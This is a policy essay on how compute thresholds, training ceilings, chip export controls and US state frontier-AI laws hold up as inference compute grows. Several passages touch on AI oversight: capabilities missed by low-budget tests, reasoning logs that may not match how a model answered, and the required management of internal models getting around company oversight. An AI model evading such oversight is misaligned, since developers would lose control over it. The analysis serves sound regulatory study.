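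He adds that a single task for an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and that total inference can far exceed the compute used in training. The total can be that large across all the tasks a popular model handles, but one ordinary task uses far less. If an agent makes 300 calls of 30,000 tokens each, and each token takes 10¹² FLOP, the task takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or around a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model. Monitoring for large amounts of computation could therefore miss a dangerous use of such a model.

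### Moving the threshold

Lawmakers cannot correct both errors by changing the number, because the two errors call for changes in opposite directions. To keep the same ratio to the largest training runs, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to rise 3.75× a year, reaching 1.4 × 10²⁶ after two years. To keep covering a fixed capability at g = 3, it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ in the same period. These two figures differ by a factor of more than 100, and at g = 10 they would differ by a factor of 1,400.

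Political pressure in the EU is mostly for a higher threshold. In July 2025, the independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models urged the Commission to raise it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Later that month, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi listed Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission was to brief member states on its plans that September.

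In February 2026 the review was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold.

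Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August.

The threshold appears to remain at 10²⁵ FLOP, though the evidence is weak. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the meeting covered a review of technological developments and several other subjects, but it mentions no change to the threshold.

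Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce the number of ordinary models that providers have to report. It would also exclude GPT-5, if Epoch AI's estimate is correct, and let every developer behind the frontier use ten times as much compute before reaching the threshold. At current growth rates, the models just below the new threshold would start to pass it within two years, and the Commission would have to decide again whether to raise it. Providers plan training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

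The Commission could make a higher threshold much safer by designating the dangerous models that fall below it. To do that, it needs clear criteria and people looking for such models, so the decision to give the criteria lower priority is harder to defend than the delay over the threshold. The Commission also needs reliable figures. In an open letter reported by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including those about compute.

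### Replacing or adding to the threshold

Regulators could also set a lower threshold for reasoning models. The Commission's 2024 answers mention possible additional thresholds, and Executive Order 14110 set a precedent by giving biological models a separate threshold. If extra inference is equivalent to about ten times more training compute, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for other models would correspond to 10²⁴ FLOP for reasoning models.

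A special threshold for reasoning models would have worked better when few models could reason at length. Most leading developers now train their models to do so, so the threshold would soon apply to nearly every important model and amount to lowering the general one. Developers of open-weight models could also avoid it easily. They could publish an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leave the reasoning training to users, few of whom would use enough compute to become providers themselves. Even a threshold of 10²³ FLOP is too high to cover some specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

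A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, would rise automatically as the largest runs grew. This suits the AI Act, whose legal test is already relative to the most advanced models. The Commission could readily calculate the threshold, because providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must report their compute. Hooker's essay recommends a threshold that adjusts over time for similar reasons.

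One wasteful run could distort such a rule. If a company used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a mediocre model, the threshold would jump to a tenth of that, 10²⁶ FLOP, and would no longer cover better models trained with less compute. Basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run would be more robust. But no relative threshold can track a fixed level of danger, because relative thresholds rise as training runs grow. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is covered when the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, after the largest run has grown 3.75-fold, an identical model is not covered, even though it can do just as much harm and more people can afford to train it.

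Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used to train it. However, their results depend heavily on how much inference compute the tester lets the model use, as the o3 preview's scores on ARC Prize's puzzles showed. A regulator who tested a model with only a little inference compute could wrongly conclude that it was below a capability limit.

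Caparelli Piochi therefore proposes that developers declare the maximum inference budget a customer can choose, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. He thinks the EU could add both requirements to its code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. They would work best for models that users reach through the developer's own servers. An open-weight model has no maximum, because its users decide how long to run it. For these models, he suggests only that the developer disclose the information in the documentation. He acknowledges that his proposals don't cover distilled models, which can inherit a teacher model's abilities without needing extra inference.

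Tests come too late to replace thresholds altogether, because they need a finished or nearly finished model. A regulator also cannot run demanding tests on every model. The most promising repair is to combine the two. Developers would have to report any model above a fairly low compute threshold and run a standard set of tests on it, and whether the stricter duties apply would depend on the results.

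The EU already has most of the legal powers for this. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, it considers benchmark scores when providers contest a classification, and it can designate models below the threshold. A low threshold would still lose coverage as efficiency improves. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, a capability first reached at 10²⁶ would take 4.2 years to become achievable below it at g = 3, twice as long as with a threshold of 10²⁵. At g = 10 it would take two years, so the Commission would still have to review the threshold regularly.

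### Ceilings on training compute

When a compute threshold serves as a filter, designation and testing can correct its mistakes, but a ceiling has no second stage to do this. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if somebody trains a dangerous model below the ceiling, governments could not reverse the failure. Developers keep many copies of a model during training, and no known method can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

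Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Once that amount falls below the legal limit, governments have to lower the limit. It may then also fall below what a small, unmonitored cluster can supply, and lowering the limit no longer helps because nobody can detect violations. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

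The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on which Barnett bases his analysis, gives an idea of how long this might take. It sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep blocking the same capability after two years, that ceiling would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at g = 3, or to 10²² FLOP at g = 10, the level at which the draft now begins to require approval.

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At half their peak speed, 16 of them perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only that much after 5.5 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 10 and 1.5 years at g = 60.

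The slower rate is probably the better guide to how quickly new dangers could emerge under a ceiling. Much of the evidence for 10× or 60× a year comes from developers catching up with existing models, some of them by distillation. A ceiling is meant to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, so there would be no model to distill them from. Some algorithmic improvements also appear to help mainly in large training runs, which the ceiling would prohibit. However, a group determined to break the rules could run its chips for longer than a year or combine several clusters. If linking them caused no loss of performance, forty permitted clusters could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year.

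Barnett considers several responses to training spread over many sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce their maximum size, though lower limits would mean tracking many more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, or leave the search to intelligence agencies, but competent adversaries might hide the traffic.

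A training ceiling also does not limit inference. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, and if longer reasoning made one of them dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference too. He notes that this may be manageable if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, since such clusters would already be supervised. It would be much harder if a few chips were enough.

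A government that doesn't want to keep lowering the compute ceiling has to slow the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would likely require some limits on AI research. His earlier study of algorithmic improvements suggests that compute limits alone won't be enough. Governments could instead keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so it would be harder to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

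This would be far more intrusive than counting operations, and in some ways harder to verify than a limit on chips. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states would be reluctant to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. Interviews with researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves, which is one reason he wants any restraint to begin before such systems exist.

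## What chip export controls still restrict when inference matters more

Export controls on chips limit both training and inference without anyone having to measure a training run, because a company that can't get a chip can't train or run models on it. But the rules restrict chips based on their technical specifications, and training and inference put different demands on a chip. Nvidia was therefore able to design a chip for China that was slow at arithmetic but better than its restricted H100 at some kinds of inference.

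### Why the two workloads need different hardware

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model simultaneously. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips must then combine their results before the next step. Slow links between them leave the chips idle during this exchange. A developer therefore wants chips with high arithmetic speed and fast connections, and usually places them close together.

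When a model generates text, the chips mostly wait for memory, according to *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk. To generate each token, a chip has to read from memory both the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. The cache grows with every token, while the arithmetic needed for the next token stays about the same. Somala writes that chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50% during training.

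A server can read the parameters once and generate a token for each of many users. But every user needs a separate cache, so memory size limits how many users the server can handle at once.

Separate requests also don't depend on one another, so data centres in different cities can handle them. Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher's observation that many of China's supposed "10,000-GPU clusters" were collections of disconnected chips. These were poorly suited to training a frontier model but could still run one.

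Older chips also stay useful longer for inference. Somala reports that chips' arithmetic speed has grown about 3× every two years, but their memory bandwidth (how fast they read from memory) has grown only about 1.6×. He estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70% of the inference performance of a current one.

The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, shows the difference most clearly.

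| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | about 1,000 trillion operations a second | about 170 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The memory figures come from Somala. The speeds are approximate, and the H20's is inferred from Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025), which described the H200 as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the H20's speed is about a sixth of the H100's and half that of the much older A100. Yet Somala reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 when serving few users at once, close to its 18% advantage in memory bandwidth.

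This advantage depends on how models are built. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduced the size of the cache by more than 90%. With a smaller cache, chips spend less time waiting for data from memory on short and medium-length texts, so arithmetic speed matters more again. Somala expects memory to remain the bottleneck for very long texts, which reasoning models and agents produce in large quantities.

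### What a fixed stock of chips can do

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and uses 50 billion of them for any one token. The parameters take up 500 GB, so holding one copy takes at least six H20s. A server with eight has 768 GB, which leaves 268 GB for caches. If each task needs a 5 GB cache, the server can handle about 50 tasks at once.

For every round of tokens, the server reads the parameters and all 50 caches, which total 750 GB. Together the eight chips can read 32 TB a second, so a round takes about 23 milliseconds and the server generates roughly 2,100 tokens a second. This uses only about a sixth of the chips' arithmetic speed, so memory bandwidth is the limit even on an H20.

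SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and Somala thinks most of them probably went to China. A million of these chips could hold 125,000 copies of the model.

| | 10,000 tokens per task | 100,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 chips | 18,000 tasks a day | 1,800 tasks a day |
| 100,000 chips | 230 million tasks a day | 23 million tasks a day |
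| 1 million chips | 2.3 billion tasks a day | 230 million tasks a day |

After a tenfold rise in inference per task, the million chips still hold 125,000 copies, but these complete only a tenth as many tasks as before. If an office worker needs 20 tasks a day, the chips can serve 11.5 million workers, down from 115 million. The real fall would be steeper, because longer tasks also need larger caches.

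Somebody who wants help with a single attack could use one server, which can still complete 1,800 of the longer tasks a day. Even if each task took 1,000 times the original amount of inference, the server could finish about 18 a day. H20s cost $10,000 to $12,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*, so the server's eight chips would cost less than $100,000. If export controls cut China's stock from a million chips to 100,000, they would remove 90% of its capacity for everyday use but probably make no difference to somebody planning a single attack.

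### Preventing, delaying or limiting use

Researchers disagree about whether the growing importance of inference makes chip controls weaker or stronger. Ord expects the controls to become less effective at "controlling AI diffusion", because more companies and countries can supply inference than can supply the clusters used for large training runs. He also expects data-centre monitoring, and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers, to become less effective.

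Heim took almost the opposite view in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview recorded around the end of 2024. A country short of chips might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. Its companies would then have less revenue to spend on chips for the next model and less user data to train it on. They could also run fewer AI agents to help with research. Heim agreed when the host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that inference scaling makes the case for export controls "even stronger".

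Ord and Heim mostly address different goals. Ord asks whether controls can stop a capability from spreading. Heim accepts that any given capability becomes easier to reach over time, and values controls because they limit how much a country can do with it. Ord's point that the same chips can run fewer copies of a model when each copy uses more inference compute supports Heim's argument.

Somala agrees with Ord that the controls of the time did little to restrict inference, but he concludes that the United States should widen them. He wants to preserve an American lead in developing and using AI, so he cares about delay as well as scale. He wanted the government to ban the H20 quickly because chips bought before a ban remain useful for years, particularly for inference.

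He also warns that better software could cancel out a shortage of chips. If China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but ran models 30 times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. He starts from a comparison in which DeepSeek's R1 was about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. That ratio appears to compare the companies' prices, which include OpenAI's profit margin. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them too. A lasting thirtyfold advantage for one country seems very unlikely.

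Greater use of inference has mixed effects on how much export controls delay a developer. The developer could use H20s in several places to generate the attempts needed for reinforcement learning, and a smaller number of fast, connected chips to update the parameters. A control that restricts only arithmetic speed therefore covers less of the training process than it used to. But the developer still needs many chips, so a control that limits its total stock would continue to slow it down.

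Heim's argument also works only if companies want more chips than they can get. In the same interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, and that most large Chinese technology companies had not increased their investment as American ones had. Either China had enough chips or demand was weak. By late 2026 the shortage was much easier to see. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier.

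### The H20 and H200 decisions

The first US rules, in 2022, limited which chips Nvidia could sell based on their arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of the links between them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and in October 2023 the government extended the controls to cover it. The H20 met the new limits by having lower arithmetic speed instead.

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well. Asia Financial reports that these restrictions covered memory bandwidth, which matters for inference, and set the threshold at 1.4 TB/s, about a third of the H20's. Nvidia then made the RTX6000D, with a bandwidth of 1.398 TB/s, just below the threshold.

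The US government lifted the H20 ban in July, but shipments had not restarted by September. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the reversal as a way to keep Chinese companies "addicted" to American technology. That aim conflicts with restricting China's compute whenever a sale adds to the total amount China has.

President Trump went further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, carried this out in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials began to decide licence applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

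According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026), the rule requires a chip's memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 GB/s and its total processing performance (TPP) to be below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. It has the arithmetic speed for training and enough memory bandwidth for inference, so this policy allowed much more than a return to selling H20s would have.

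The rule also caps exports to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For inference at scale, such a cap probably matters more than small changes to the permitted specifications. However, China's allowance grows with American purchases.

Very few H200s reached mainland China at first, largely because of the Chinese government's decisions. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer said the company had made no revenue from the sales and didn't know whether China would allow any imports. By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200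 AI* reported that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

China approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, CNA put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

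The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. If Beijing released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would add as much arithmetic speed as 3.6 million H20s. The effect of US controls on China's chip stock therefore depends heavily on political decisions in both countries, which can change that effect within months, much faster than algorithmic progress does.

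### Rented chips in other countries

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Biden administration announced new export rules in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the Malaysian capacity, he said, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

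Remote access has grown since then. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

BIS tried to close this gap with a new rule on 16 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

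The 12 million TPP limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about ten months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model that reaches the threshold while staying within the limit.

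For inference, 750 H100s in eight-chip servers could hold 93 copies of the 500-billion-parameter model and complete about a million 10,000-token tasks a day. If each task needed ten times as much inference, they could complete about 100,000 a day. That is far too few tasks for a service used across China, but plenty for a small group looking for flaws in software.

TPP is also a poor unit for limiting inference, because it counts only arithmetic speed. Twelve million TPP would cover either 750 H100s or about 4,500 chips with the H20's specifications, but the 4,500 chips would have about seven times as much total memory bandwidth. Even if the rule covered such chips, it would let a company rent much more inference on slow chips with high memory bandwidth than on fast ones. A second limit on total memory bandwidth would correct this.

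Inference is also easy to divide between sites. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. If a company sends unrelated requests to five data centres, each below the limit, BIS will have to decide whether they share a workload. This question matters much less for training, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule could restrict a little or a lot. Suppose it removed all the rented compute, and this was a quarter of China's total. If the remaining stock doubled every year, China would regain its previous total in about five months. Recovery would take longer if exports and domestic production grew slowly.

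### Chinese chips for inference

Chinese chips can be useful for inference without matching Nvidia's best. Somala reports that DeepSeek got Huawei's Ascend 910C to deliver 60% of the H100's inference performance by optimising its software for the chip. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of these and 300,000 of another model, the 910B, in 2025.

Huawei's plans were small compared with the supply of H20s. Even if each 910B performed as well as a 910C, the 400,000 chips would provide about as much inference capacity as 240,000 H100s. A million H20s would provide about as much as 1.2 million H100s, if their 20% advantage holds. When Somala was writing, banning the H20 could therefore have removed several times more inference capacity than Huawei planned to add that year.

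Huawei has since gained market share, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips has fallen from a near-monopoly to almost nothing, according to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Chinese manufacturers generally still struggle to match leading American chips, partly because other export controls limit their access to advanced manufacturing equipment.

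Beijing has assigned work to domestic and foreign chips roughly according to their strengths. CNA cites a report that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 Nvidia H200s in total, for training. If domestic chips can handle most inference, China can use any Nvidia chips it gets for training, which Chinese chips do worst.

Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia cards suggest that China's domestic chip supply still falls far short of demand. In October 2026, the Indian Express reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference. US rules don't restrict exports of the card, which has 84 GB of memory according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. A year earlier, big Chinese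 companies had shown little interest in the RTX6000D, which performs similarly. At the time, they found it too expensive and hoped that Washington would allow better chips.

Nvidia told its partners that it might deliver only 5 to 10% of the cards they had ordered, or 150,000 to 300,000 for the three companies. If the cards have about the same memory bandwidth as the RTX6000D, that many would add as much bandwidth as 50,000 to 100,000 H20s. Production capacity currently limits this supply more than the export rules do. Nvidia plans to use much of its 2027 manufacturing capacity for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

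Controls on high-bandwidth memory may do more to limit Chinese inference chips. Heim pointed out in 2024 that the US had begun to restrict this memory, and that this probably hurts deployment more than training. Huawei can partly make up for slow arithmetic by using more chips, but a chip needs fast memory to be useful for generating text. If China learns to make enough of this memory itself, export controls will limit how widely it can use AI much less, even if it still can't make the fastest training chips.

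## How rules on AI developers hold up under the same changes

Chip controls and compute thresholds depend on amounts of compute, so they weaken when the same amount can do more. Duties on AI companies don't have to weaken in this way. If a law requires a developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, the duty is the same whether a model gained the ability in pre-training, learned it through reinforcement learning or shows it only after an hour of reasoning. Duties to protect model weights and report accidents don't depend on the training method either.

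The clause that decides which companies have these duties is more fragile. It still relies mainly on training compute in the three American state laws on frontier AI and in the EU's AI Act.

### The case for regulating companies

American regulators oversee many banks and insurers as whole companies, but approve drugs one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the risks arise. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them.

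Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models, or an employee could sabotage a developer's safety systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does have that knowledge. A regulator who examined each model separately might approve both.

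They therefore suggest that the law cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Lawmakers could count spending on compute alone, or combine a company test with a model test. In one version of the combined test, a developer that had trained a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or with $100 million of compute, would have to manage the risks of all its activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting FLOP. For example, regulators would still have to decide whether to count operations twice when a training run crashes and restarts, and what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release.

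A law that covers the company doesn't have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and change the software around them, so a duty to report each new model is likely to cause disputes about which changes count. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in its models, and sooner if it was about to make a decision likely to increase capability substantially.

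A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and the state AI laws add together the revenue of affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts to evade the trigger to be obvious because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

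### How a spending trigger ages

Over time, a fixed spending trigger starts to cover companies behind the frontier, but more slowly than a compute threshold does. If a company's spending grows 2.5× a year, it takes two and a half years to go from $100 million to $1 billion. Because chips also get cheaper, its training compute grows tenfold in 21 months.

For a fixed capability, however, the spending trigger becomes outdated faster, because compute gets cheaper as well as algorithms improving. If the efficiency rate is 3× a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $49 million in two years. At an efficiency rate of 10×, it would cost about $4.4 million. A new company could then train an equally dangerous model and stay far below the trigger.

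A spending trigger covers everything the largest developers build, including cheap models such as o1-mini. It can still miss a dangerous model from an unknown company, but a compute threshold can miss one from an unknown or a famous company with equal ease.

It also covers large companies whose models are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition is limited to research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would leave out an insurer that spends heavily on software to process claims, but it would still include a company that spent $1 billion on a mediocre chatbot. How much this matters depends on the duties, which they deliberately leave open. They describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. A company with harmless models loses little by reporting twice a year that it has found nothing dangerous, but could lose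 a great deal if it needed a licence for every training run.

### What the laws require, and of whom

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two tests. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state Senate passed also uses them. The governor signed that bill on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

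Large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks. The four regimes differ mainly in reporting, audits and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
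| Test for the full duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation, with no revenue test |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of days in the Act |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | Not in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

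The revenue test only narrows the state laws' coverage, so it doesn't make them entity-based regulation. A company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier developer, even if it has $50 billion in revenue. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, a company whose largest model was GPT-5 would have none of these duties.

The two tests also leave a wealthy start-up with few obligations. Suppose it raises $3 billion and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations before it has any customers. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

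Even a company that has already crossed the compute threshold has few duties for a later model that falls below it. The table shows what happens if a large frontier developer trains its next model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, perhaps because a better method needs less compute.

| Duty | Does it apply to the new model? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, only to models above 10²⁶ |
| Public report on release | No |
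| Incident reports | No, though California and Illinois encourage them |
| Risk summaries on internal use | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes in California, but not clearly in Illinois |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes, because the EU threshold is 10²⁵ |

Unlike the other state duties, California's whistleblower rules cover dangers from any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size. If a safety researcher at a frontier developer found that a small model could help somebody build a weapon, the company couldn't punish her for telling the state's attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although the law firm presents Illinois's as an advance on California.

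The EU's systemic-risk duties also don't apply to models below 10²⁵ FLOP unless the European Commission designates them. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation. The simplest fix would be to cover companies that meet either a compute test or a spending test, one of the designs Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

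### Testing at different inference budgets

A company that has to test its models must also decide how much inference compute to allow in each test. Governments and developers often rely on pre-release tests run with a fixed compute budget. These tests don't show what the same weights can do when they reason for longer, a problem Caparelli Piochi calls an "evaluation staleness gap".

Suppose a model finds a working attack on 1% of its attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model is almost certain to get one.

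Testing with many attempts can be expensive. ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview cost $4,560 per puzzle with 1,024 attempts, and at that rate a test with 500 tasks would have cost about $2.3 million. A cheaper method is to run a sample of tasks at several budgets, each ten times the last, and see whether the score is still rising. If it is, the tester should treat the highest score as a lower bound. This would also help with open-weight models. Nobody can recall their weights, so developers have to allow for users who will have cheaper chips in a few years.

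The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly does this. It commits signatories to tests that bring out as much of a model's ability as possible, and mentions changing the compute used during the test as one way to do so. The tests should also match what realistic attackers could achieve. But the code sets no minimum amount of compute for the tests, so signatories have to judge how much an attacker would use.

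The state laws leave even more to the developer. A large frontier developer has to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but it could test with a small inference budget and still comply. It also decides when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new public report. If it lets customers use ten times more inference on a released model, it could reasonably claim that it hasn't modified the model, because the weights are the same. Regular reports on capabilities the company has newly discovered, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover this case.

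Longer reasoning causes problems for auditors too. Caparelli Piochi warns that auditors can't examine reasoning that developers hide, and that visible reasoning isn't a reliable account of how a model reached its answer. He proposes that developers log models' reasoning in regulated uses. The law can require companies to show auditors these logs, but that wouldn't ensure the logged reasoning matches how the model reached its answer.

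These gaps are easier to fix than an outdated compute threshold. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, and could use that power to ask the companies already covered which inference budgets they tested. A regulator could raise the required budget every year without deciding again who has to comply.

### Models used inside the company

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it to customers. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each task needed 100 times more inference, the chips could still run tens of thousands of copies. The company could use all of them for its own research.

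Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend on the model and the systems connected to it, as well as the trading strategy and the staff in charge. Outsiders would have no product to test. Ord adds that if developers use more inference during training, policymakers may know less about the best models and be less prepared for them.

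Under the state laws, a large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule, while those in New York and Illinois need the regulator's agreement to do so. The summaries are confidential, and the company must publish a report only when it makes the model available to others.

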